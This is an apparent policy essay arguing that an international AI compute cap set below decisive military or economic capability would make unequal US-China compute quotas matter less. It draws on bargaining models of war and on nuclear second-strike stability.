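# Capping AI compute below decisive capability so that unequal national quotas matter less

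## Unequal compute quotas and the case for a low cap

An international treaty on AI compute would limit the processing capacity that states may use to build and operate artificial intelligence. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is physical. An algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick, whereas AI chips sit in large data centers and, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of them. But the United States has several times as much compute as China, so almost any treaty that starts from what each side already has would leave China with less, and China may refuse it for that reason. One answer is to set the limits so low that neither side could build AI that gives a decisive military or economic edge. How the two sides split the permitted compute would then matter much less.

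### Compute and three ways to limit it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations, called FLOP. They usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia processor that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic common in AI training. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

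Training produces a model by using a program to adjust billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the model does its tasks well. This compute is used once per model and is measured in total FLOP. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running the finished model takes additional compute. Each copy that answers questions or writes software occupies chips for as long as it works, so the number of chips determines how many copies can work at once.

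A treaty could set a training cap, a quota for each state, or a capability ceiling. A training cap is the largest training run anyone may carry out, and it is the same for every state. A quota is the total compute one state may hold or use, and the ratio is one state's quota divided by another's. A capability ceiling limits what AI systems may be able to do, however much compute went into them. People who propose compute limits usually want a capability ceiling but settle for limits on FLOP and chips because inspectors can count those.

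An equal cap on training removes only part of the inequality, because it doesn't limit compute used outside frontier training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines: a firm with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many. RAND also reports that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, likewise finds a great deal of AI compute that the top laboratories are not using.

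An equal limit on research compute can widen the inequality in the compute that remains. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) examines what would happen if the United States restrained its spending on AI research but kept deploying AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half a unit into research and an American laboratory matches it, China has 0.5 units left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack was writing about a slowdown that serves American interests, not a treaty, but the same arithmetic applies to a treaty that equalises research compute and leaves the rest of each side's compute unrestricted.

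### Relative and absolute gains

International relations scholars distinguish between absolute and relative gains. A state's absolute gain is what an agreement brings it compared with having no agreement, and its relative gain is what the agreement brings it compared with its rival. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states have to attend to relative gains. No higher authority protects the weaker party, so a state that gains from a deal still has to worry that a partner that gains more may one day use the surplus against it. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed this idea as the formula U = V − k(W − V), where U is the value a state places on the deal, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to the other. The state that gets 3 accepts if its k is 0.5, since 3 −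 0.5 × 2 = 2, but refuses if its k is 2, since 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, even though the deal would have left it better off. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries, higher in security than in trade, and higher where the partner can easily convert its payoff into power.

Institutionalists, most prominently Robert Keohane, replied that states mostly pursue their own gains and that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. Institutions help reduce cheating by monitoring states, spreading information, and making a reputation for keeping agreements valuable. The two camps differ over how large k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, usually is. The extremes are easy to rule out. Two states that cared only about relative gains, for example, would never sign a treaty, because every treaty would be zero-sum. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains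 also fades as the number of states grows, because a loss against one partner matters less when there are many others. His result helps little here, because AI compute is close to a two-state case and the two states are rivals.

A state could refuse a compute treaty that it believes would make it safer. Suppose the United States and China both think that unrestrained AI development risks an accident neither could contain. Both would gain from a limit, but China may still prefer that risk to a treaty that writes its inferiority into law, and the United States may reject equal quotas because they would give up an advantage it has paid for. Both governments showed this concern about relative advantage in the autumn of 2026, before anyone had proposed a quota. Several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had called for tighter regulation of frontier AI. *U.S. And China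 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a conspiracy to give China the advantage, while China's leadership and state-backed media treated Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give it to the United States.

### How unequal a freeze would be

The simplest quota is a freeze, in which each state keeps the compute it has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate, published on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dan Wang also gives roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, and Parrack uses 9 to 1. RAND's older figures, from the spring of 2025, were 77% and 12%, or a little over 6 to 1.

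Other counts show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. Most of the difference between counts probably comes from what each includes. The ownership figure omits smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips alone could change it substantially. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little of China's infrastructure is visible to outsiders.

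Even with this uncertainty, the ratio is far from equal, but the uncertainty would matter in negotiations. If China declared only its legal chips, its quota would be below what it really has, but declaring the smuggled ones would mean admitting to them. According to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the October estimate, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chip models. A quota in chips would therefore be a quite different treaty from a quota in operations. About 18% of total compute is in neither country, based on Epoch AI's October shares, and negotiators would have to decide whether a data centre in the Gulf counts against the state that hosts it, the company that owns it or the customer that rents it.

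The date of a freeze also matters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so a treaty that took a year longer to negotiate would freeze much larger stocks. It might also freeze a worse ratio for China. 何 reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. On those numbers, Beijing should want an early freeze. But a government that expects its chip industry to catch up eventually would not want one, and would see any freeze as a way to stop the industry from catching up.

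The case for a low cap depends on the fact that China's stock, though smaller, is still large in absolute terms. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of the Chinese total, the total is about two million. Working together at the same efficiency, those chips could in principle complete the training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in five days. Under a training cap at or below that size, China could train a model as large as any the United States could lawfully train. Even without a cap, American laboratories lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months according to Wang's figures, despite a sevenfold advantage in compute. Under a cap, the United States could still use its larger stock to make more training attempts, run more experiments and deploy more copies of its models.

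### The argument in steps

The case for a low cap starts from the reason states care about relative gains at all. In Grieco's terms, it leaves the gap W − V where it is and tries to shrink k. One can set it out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. **States fear a rival's advantage because the rival can use it.** A lead that nobody could ever turn into coercion, conquest or lasting economic dominance would be an irritation and no reason to reject a treaty. The question here is when an unequal share becomes a threat, which the political scientist Robert Powell modelled in 1991 by letting the cost of war decide whether relative gains matter.
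2. **The holder can use an AI advantage decisively only above some level of capability.** This is the decisive level: the capability at which a state could coerce or defeat its rival at acceptable cost, or outgrow it beyond recovery. Testing the premise means asking what would count as a decisive military advantage, and then, separately, what would count as a decisive economic one.
3. **The treaty holds both states below that level.** Someone has to turn a capability into a number of FLOP, as a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, tries to do. Someone also has to recognise the level before either state reaches it. And the limits have to hold, or at least end safely, which is a problem for any temporary arrangement, including Plan A, a proposal to slow AI development by international agreement.
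4. **Therefore the ratio between the quotas matters little.** For this to help a treaty, both governments have to believe it. That raises the question of what happens when they disagree about where the decisive level lies, and of whether states in earlier arms treaties accepted unequal numbers on similar grounds.

Below the decisive level, the state with more compute would still earn more from AI, do more science with it and perhaps spy better. The case for a low cap is only that these benefits would not be worth refusing a treaty over, provided the treaty also protects both sides from something they fear more.

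The argument depends mostly on the premise about a decisive level, which assumes a threshold. If each extra unit of compute instead adds a little more power over the rival, then there is no safe range for the cap, and lowering it only makes the inequality less harmful. Parrack and RAND both describe something closer to this gradual picture. Parrack estimates that a ninefold edge in compute means about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. RAND likewise expects the larger AI workforce to compound into a broader economic advantage over time.

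Both were describing a world without a cap, where the workers keep improving. Under a cap, having nine times as many mediocre assistants may not give a decisive advantage. But a training cap alone can't ensure this, because it limits how good each copy can be but not how many copies there are. A treaty that relies on this argument has to keep both the largest training run and total compute low enough that all of the bigger side's permitted AI, taken together, stays below the decisive level.

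Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relationship held between the two countries, a compute ratio of 9 to 1 would make research about three times as fast. That is still a large advantage when both states are working towards the threshold of decisive capability, so it matters how far below that threshold the cap is set.

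### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about compute. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI", but the commitments are nearly the same. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other.

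Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition, which seems right, because a rule that keeps humans in charge of major military operations applies equally to both sides, whatever the ratio of their chip counts.

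American chip policy was moving the other way. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two governments have announced no training cap, quota or capability ceiling. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

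## When an unequal share becomes a threat

Grieco's formula takes k, the weight a state puts on its rival's larger payoff, as given. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain where that weight comes from. The states in his model care only about what they end up with, but they behave as if they cared about the gap between their payoff and a rival's only when the rival could use that gap to attack profitably. The case for a low compute cap applies this idea to AI.

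### Trade first, force later

Powell's game has two states and two stages. In the first stage, the states trade, and each decides how open to keep its market. Both do well when both markets are open, but each does better if it taxes the other's goods while the other's market stays open. These choices determine how the gains from trade are divided. In the second stage, either state can attack, and a state that gained more than the other in the first stage is more likely to win. Powell varies the cost of fighting and keeps the states' preferences fixed.

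A simplified version with illustrative payoffs shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose each state gets 3 per round from open trade, 2 if both impose tariffs, and 0 if they don't trade. A state that puts a tariff on an open partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. If force is impossible, the partner can punish this by closing its market in the second round, which leaves the cheat with a total of 4. If both states keep their markets open in the first round, each gets 3 then and 2 in the second round, when both impose tariffs because neither fears later punishment. That total of 5 is more than a state gets by cheating, so both keep their markets open in the first round and neither has to care about the gap between their gains.

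Suppose the cheat can attack between the rounds, and its 4-to-1 lead guarantees victory. It then takes the whole second-round pot of 4, minus the cost of war, c. Cheating and then attacking earns 8 − c in total, which is more than 5 whenever c is below 3. In that case, the threat of closing the market no longer deters cheating, because a conqueror doesn't need its victim to trade. With c = 1, neither state dares to open its market, although both would be richer if they did, and an observer would conclude that they were obsessed with relative gains. With c = 4, the same two states trade freely.

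In a compute treaty, the gap would come from the agreed terms rather than from cheating, but the mechanism is the same. A state that expects its rival to turn extra compute into an easy victory will refuse even a treaty that benefits it. If the rival would lose more by fighting than it would gain by winning, the extra compute is a smaller problem. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a 2025 essay for politics students, concludes from Powell's work that how much states worry about relative gains needs to be explained rather than assumed. The usual realist explanation, that no authority stands above states, is not enough on its own, because that condition is constant and the level of worry varies.

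In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignores other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One such source may be long-standing enmity, which Grieco expected to raise k and which does not go away just because an attack has become unprofitable. A low cap can therefore reduce k, but Grieco would not expect it to bring k to zero.

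### The bargaining threshold

A simple calculation shows when an attack pays. Let V be the value of everything two states dispute, which could include territory, markets or one side's independence. One of them currently holds a share q of it. This is a share of the things the states want, not of the compute; compute matters because it affects who would win. If that state attacks, it wins everything with probability p, and it pays the cost of war c whether it wins or loses. Attack pays only if

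pV − c > qV, which is the same as p > q + c/V.

If V = 100, q = 0.5 and c = 30, the state already has 50. With p = 0.7, war is worth 70 − 30 = 40, so the state stays at peace. With p = 0.8, war is worth 80 − 30 = 50, the same as peace. So an advantage that raises p from 0.5 to as much as 0.8 gives the state no reason to attack.

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models this comparison as part of a longer negotiation. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and each can accept, make a counter-offer or fight. The probability of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the existing distribution of benefits. It is zero when the gap is small, because neither state would gain enough from fighting to make up for its losses. Once the gap is large enough that at least one state prefers fighting to the status quo, the probability of war generally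 rises as the gap grows.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily lead to war. With p = 0.9, an attack is worth 60 to a state that holds 50, so its threat is credible and its rival is better off handing over 10 than fighting. Powell shows that bargaining in his model never breaks down when each side knows the other's payoffs, however unequal their power. War in this model requires uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight, one of several causes of war that James Fearon set out in 1995. For the weaker party in a compute treaty, the decisive level is therefore the point at which it starts making concessions under threat, even without a war.

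That point moves with the stakes, the existing division and the cost of war:

| Stakes V | Current share q | Cost of war c | Attack pays only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 1.10 (never) |

The last row resembles a war between nuclear powers. If even a victor would suffer more than the prize is worth, an AI advantage that only raised p would never be decisive. But AI could also lower c, for instance by helping one side to destroy or intercept the other's missiles, and the two effects together can make attack worthwhile when neither would alone. With V = 100, q = 0.5 and c = 30, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 makes war worth 40, and halving c while p stays at 0.5 makes it worth 35. Both are below qV = 50, but making both changes raises the value of war to 55. Someone who judged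 an AI system only by how many battles it would win could easily set the cap too high.

The threshold also has a lower side, because the rival makes the same calculation. If each side would lose 30 to war damage, neither attacks as long as p stays between 0.2 and 0.8. But equal quotas can be less safe than unequal ones. Suppose the United States holds 70 of the 100 and China 30, and each would lose 10 to war damage. If American power gives p = 0.7, neither side gains by attacking. If equal compute lowers p to 0.5, war is worth 40 to China, which has only 30, so China has a reason to demand more. In Powell's model, peace depends on power matching the existing division, so equal power guarantees peace only where the division is also equal. A Chinese negotiator could fairly reply that China objects to the existing division.

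The historical evidence for or against this is weak. Of the statistical studies that Powell lists, some found even distributions of power more stable, some found uneven ones more stable, and some found no significant relation. If he is right that stability depends on the gap between power and benefits, studies that measured power alone would probably get such mixed results. His model also has three important limits. It includes only two states, power stays fixed during the bargaining, and a war ends with one side taking everything. The fixed distribution of power is the most serious limit here, because an AI treaty would have to last while power was changing.

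### From AI advantage to military odds

The threshold is a value of p, the probability of winning, but a treaty would limit compute. Translating the threshold into a compute cap requires knowing how p changes with an AI advantage, and nobody knows the shape of that relationship. Three possible shapes have quite different implications for a low cap.

The AI advantage runs from 0, where the sides are level and p = 0.5, to 10, where p is about 0.95. In the step version, AI makes no difference to a war until the advantage reaches 6, and then p jumps to 0.95. In the S-curve version, p rises slowly, then steeply around 6, then levels off. In the straight-line version, every unit of advantage adds 0.045 to p. The table keeps V = 100 and q = 0.5, and its right-hand columns give the largest advantage at which attacking still isn't worthwhile.

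| Shape | p at advantage 2 | p at 4 | p at 8 | Safe limit if c = 30 | Safe limit if c = 20 | Safe limit if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | just under 6 | just under 6 | just under 6 |
| S-curve | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Straight line | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Even with the straight line, there is a range in which attacking isn't worthwhile, because war is costly. At c = 30 that range is slightly wider than it is with the step. But its upper limit depends entirely on the estimate of c. If war would cost 10 instead of 30, the safe limit falls by two-thirds, and a cap that looked cautious is far too high. The same error doesn't change the limit with the step and changes it only modestly with the S-curve. Treaty designers will never know the cost of a hypothetical war to within a factor of three, so in practice a low cap depends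 on the relationship being a step or an S-curve.

The shape of the curve also determines whether the ratio matters below the cap. Suppose that under a cap, a ratio of 2 to 1 gives the larger side an advantage of 1, and a ratio of 9 to 1 gives it an advantage of 4. With a step, p is 0.50 in both cases, so negotiators could settle on either ratio without changing the odds. With an S-curve, p rises from 0.50 to 0.52. With a straight line, it rises from about 0.55 to 0.68, and a government would have good reason to contest even small differences in quotas. Parrack and RAND describe a gradual relationship, which is closer to the straight line. This is a problem for the argument unless a cap flattens the line.

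### What an edge buys without a war

An advantage below the threshold may still be worth something to its holder, although we have assumed otherwise so far. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. States can use arms to deter attack and take territory, but arms also influence how they resolve other disputes. A stronger state therefore gets better settlements even if it would never start a war.

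The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. With p = 0.5 and a loss of 30 to each side from fighting, the first state prefers any settlement above 20 to a war, and its rival prefers any settlement that leaves the first state with less than 80. If they settle at the midpoint, the first state gets 50. If p rises to 0.68, still well below the threshold of 0.8, the range becomes 38 to 98 and the midpoint becomes 68. The first state gains 18 without having a reason to attack at either value of p.

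Whether it would get those 18 depends on the kind of dispute. In Powell's 1996 model, the status quo already assigns the whole prize, and a state that wouldn't fight for more has no credible way to demand it. This seems to describe borders and alliances fairly well. Fearon's assumption looks more realistic for tariffs, technical standards and access to minerals, which are negotiated repeatedly. The United States and China have many disputes of both kinds.

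Fearon's objection limits the argument for a low cap but doesn't refute it. Below the decisive level, the weaker state is safe from conquest and threats of conquest, but it may still do worse in ordinary bargaining. How much worse again depends on the shape of the relationship. At an advantage of 4, the weaker side loses 18 in the middle settlement if the relationship is a straight line, 2 if it is an S-curve and nothing if it is a step. A government that values protection from an AI accident at 5 should accept a loss of 2 but not 18.

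That comparison assumes the weaker state would be level with its rival if there were no treaty, but China wouldn't be, at least at first. If the American advantage would otherwise reach 8 and the treaty holds it to 4, China's middle settlement improves from 14 to 32 even on the straight line. A Chinese government that refused such a treaty on grounds of relative gains would have to believe it could catch up on its own.

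A low cap may be a harder sacrifice for the United States than for the weaker state. If its advantage falls from 8 to 4, the United States loses 18 on the straight line, 41 on the S-curve and 45 with a step. So the steep shapes that reassure the weaker state also make a low cap the biggest sacrifice for a state confident of passing the threshold first. Washington would need some other reason to sign, such as doubt that it would win the race or fear of what the winner would build.

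Fearon's model also provides an argument for limits. States can cooperate by arming less, but only if neither becomes so weak that the other would prefer to attack, a condition he calls the war constraint. Buying arms for deterrence makes this constraint harder to satisfy. The spending reduces what a state gets out of peace, which makes war relatively more attractive to it, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. Buying those arms then lowers the value of peace for the rival as well. A treaty that spared both sides an AI race could reverse this cycle, but only if forces outside the treaty, above all nuclear weapons, still deterred an attack.

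### Small advantages that add up

A settlement that favours the stronger state could also make it stronger in the next dispute. Fearon (1996) analysed this problem for territory in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each period of the paper's model, one state proposes a new division of the territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The territory a state holds at the end of one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next.

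In the threshold calculation, the costs of war protect the weaker state, because its rival has to start a war to gain anything. In Fearon's game, the stronger state takes a small piece, and the weaker state must decide whether to fight over it. The piece usually isn't worth a war, so the same costs now protect the stronger state. Fearon borrows the term "salami tactics" for a long series of these gains, each too small to fight over.

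His equations give the size of the slice. For a straight-line relationship between territory and military odds, and a weaker state that is neutral towards risk, the slice in each period is

c(1 − δ)²

where c is the weaker state's cost of war and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. With δ = 0.9, permanent control of everything is worth 10 periods' income. Let a war cost 3 of those 10, the same proportion as before. The slice is then 3 × 0.01, or 3% of the territory. A state that starts with half takes the rest in 17 periods, and at no point does its rival prefer to fight. More patient states give up less each time, because they think harder about what the loss will do to their future position.

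Fearon finds that the long-run outcome depends on how sensitive the military odds are to resources. If a small gain in resources changes the odds a lot, the weaker state eventually loses everything or nearly everything. If it changes them little, the concessions stop at a stable and roughly balanced division. This makes the flat part of an S-curve useful for a compute treaty, since an advantage there gives a state little benefit now and does little to increase its advantage later.

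A fixed quota also prevents a state from turning the gains from its AI directly into more AI compute. A state that wins a trade dispute under the treaty gets richer, but it can't spend the money on compute beyond its quota. It can still spend it on missiles, research or allies, so its other kinds of power can keep growing.

Fearon's analysis also shows the danger of a steep threshold. As long as the odds of winning a war change continuously with territory, the stronger state can always find a demand small enough for its rival to accept, so there is no war. But the odds might jump once an army has crossed a river or a mountain range. War can then break out even between states that know everything about each other, because the state about to cross can't credibly promise not to demand more once it has crossed.

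A decisive level of AI could be such a river. Suppose a state holds 50 of the 100 and has an even chance of winning all 100 in a war that would do it 30 worth of damage, so that fighting now is worth 20. If its rival crosses the decisive level, its chance falls to 0.05 and a war would be worth −25, so it would surrender everything rather than fight. A state that expects this to happen soon may prefer to fight now, so the steep rise that makes a low cap safe also makes a rival's approach to the cap frightening.

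Laboratory evidence also supports this. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds of winning a fight shifted towards one player between the stages. The declining player could accept the rising player's offer or fight. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make binding commitments, and high fighting costs nearly eliminated them in some conditions. Communication and repeated play also reduced them. People playing for modest sums are a poor substitute for governments, but the game isolates the effect of the size of the shift, which a low cap is meant to reduce.

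### Conditions for the argument to hold

These models together imply four conditions under which a low cap would make the ratio between quotas matter little.

1. The relationship between AI advantage and military odds has a flat stretch and then a steep rise. This depends on more than AI. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend Fearon's 2018 model and find that additional arms raise the chance of victory most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched. If either attack or defence has a large built-in advantage, extra arms matter less. An AI advantage might therefore count for little in a field where defence is easy and for a lot where neither side has the edge. Governments are bad at telling which situation they are in. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that the attackers expected to be quick and that turned into years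 of attrition, including Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980.

2. Both states are on the flat stretch, counting everything the treaty permits them to run. They also have to stay there while the threshold itself moves. A new missile defence could lower the cost of war, or a crisis over Taiwan could raise the stakes, and either would bring the decisive level down towards two states whose compute hadn't changed. The cap needs room for this as well as for errors about AI.

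3. Small advantages don't accumulate. The quotas can't grow with a state's wealth or with its success in other disputes, and what a state earns from its permitted AI can't buy a decisive advantage by another route. This is probably the hardest condition to check, because each step would look like ordinary commerce or ordinary diplomacy.

4. Neither state can leave the treaty easily. If a state could quit and cross the decisive level within weeks, its rival would have to judge it by the compute it could use after quitting, and a larger quota would again be a head start. The steeper the threshold, the stricter this condition becomes, since a state that arrives a month late on a gentle slope has lost a little, while at a cliff it may have lost everything. The cap therefore has to be far enough below the decisive level for the other side to notice a departure and respond before the odds change.

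## What would count as a decisive military advantage

A low cap works best if AI has little effect on military odds below some threshold and a large effect above it. There is good reason to expect roughly this pattern between nuclear powers. A state that loses every conventional battle can still destroy its enemy's cities, so the enemy gains little from its victories until it can prevent that retaliation. An advantage over a nuclear power is therefore decisive only if it removes that power's ability to strike back or makes that ability irrelevant.

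### Retaliation as the standard

James Fearon, whose bargaining models appeared above, applied this standard to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Fearon draws on Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Contests between great powers used to resemble wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Fearon compares today's contests to auctions, in which states bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army.

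North Korea is the usual example of why a large economic advantage may not be decisive. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousandfold. The two allies still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker could remove it by destroying the weapons, cutting them off from orders, or intercepting them after launch. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage in similar terms, as disabling every other state's arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. Making retaliation irrelevant would take something stranger, such as an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Fearon says he doesn't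 know what could be done about that.

A calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much confidence an attacker needs. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs it D. Leaving out the cost of mounting the attack, striking pays only if

πV > (1 − π)D, which is the same as π > D/(V + D).

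An attacker needs to be 91% sure of success if retaliation would do ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, and 99% sure if it would do a hundred times as much. The paper applies this only to nuclear standoffs. It assumes that whoever builds AGI first will dominate so completely that no rival will be capable of a second strike, which Fearon disputes.

Confidence of 99% is hard to reach because the attacker has to destroy everything. Suppose the defender has 20 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

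| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 0.01 |

The chance of destroying all 20 stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, and a low cap depends on that kind of threshold. The average number of survivors falls steadily, however, and Winter-Levy describes a disagreement among nuclear strategists about which of the two matters. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal means little, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, every improvement is worth having and there is no threshold. China therefore has grounds to worry about American progress well before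 the US could destroy its whole arsenal.

The table is also based on the assumption that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine at once, or a good decoy might protect them all.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. To find them, AI would have to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and track every submarine at the same time. Better software could help, but the attacker would also have to build the sensors, the satellites and a very large fleet of undersea drones, and put some of them in waters the other side patrols. The defender can respond with jamming or with decoys that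 play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

That forecast depends on how fast research moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The United States, meanwhile, is building submarines at the old speed. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. In the OpenAI example, before the last of the twelve submarines had first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what anyone had expected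 by the end of the class's life.

These figures imply that the class retires around 2080. Research would reach the level expected for 2080 by 2035 at ten times the normal speed, by 2040 at five times, and by 2055 at twice. The danger to the submarines therefore increases gradually with the speed of research, and there is no threshold speed at which they become unsafe.

In this example, the advantage comes from a great deal of ordinary research on magnets, materials and signal processing, done by many copies of a model over many years, although no single model can find a submarine. Pruet and colleagues mention superconductors as one possible source, since better ones could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, and AI is starting to help in the search for them. A capability ceiling based only on whether a model could locate submarines would miss this research. To prevent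 the advantage, a treaty has to limit how much research AI can do in total, which depends on quotas as well as on the training cap.

It is uncertain how much AI speeds up military science. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were still very few measurements of AI's effect on the pace of science. They contrast Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories. A discovery that helps detect submarines also has to be turned into a working sensor network before it threatens them, and the submarines' owner can use the same science to hide them better.

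Finding mobile missiles takes less new hardware. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, so AI could narrow the search using existing data. The necessary software could arrive in months, and China might not notice. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) identified the main hurdle, which is that the attacker has to find and follow all of a country's mobile systems. Countermeasures are also cheap. A state can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

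### Missile defence

A state with a near-perfect missile defence could stop its rival's missiles in flight without having to destroy them before launch. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, follow perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, but rivals have good reason to hide or falsify the data on decoys that it would have to learn from. The interceptors are the larger expense. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

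Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could change the economics of missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending race. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of orbital interceptors, plus the satellites and undersea drones needed to track submarines, while its rival still paid the old prices.

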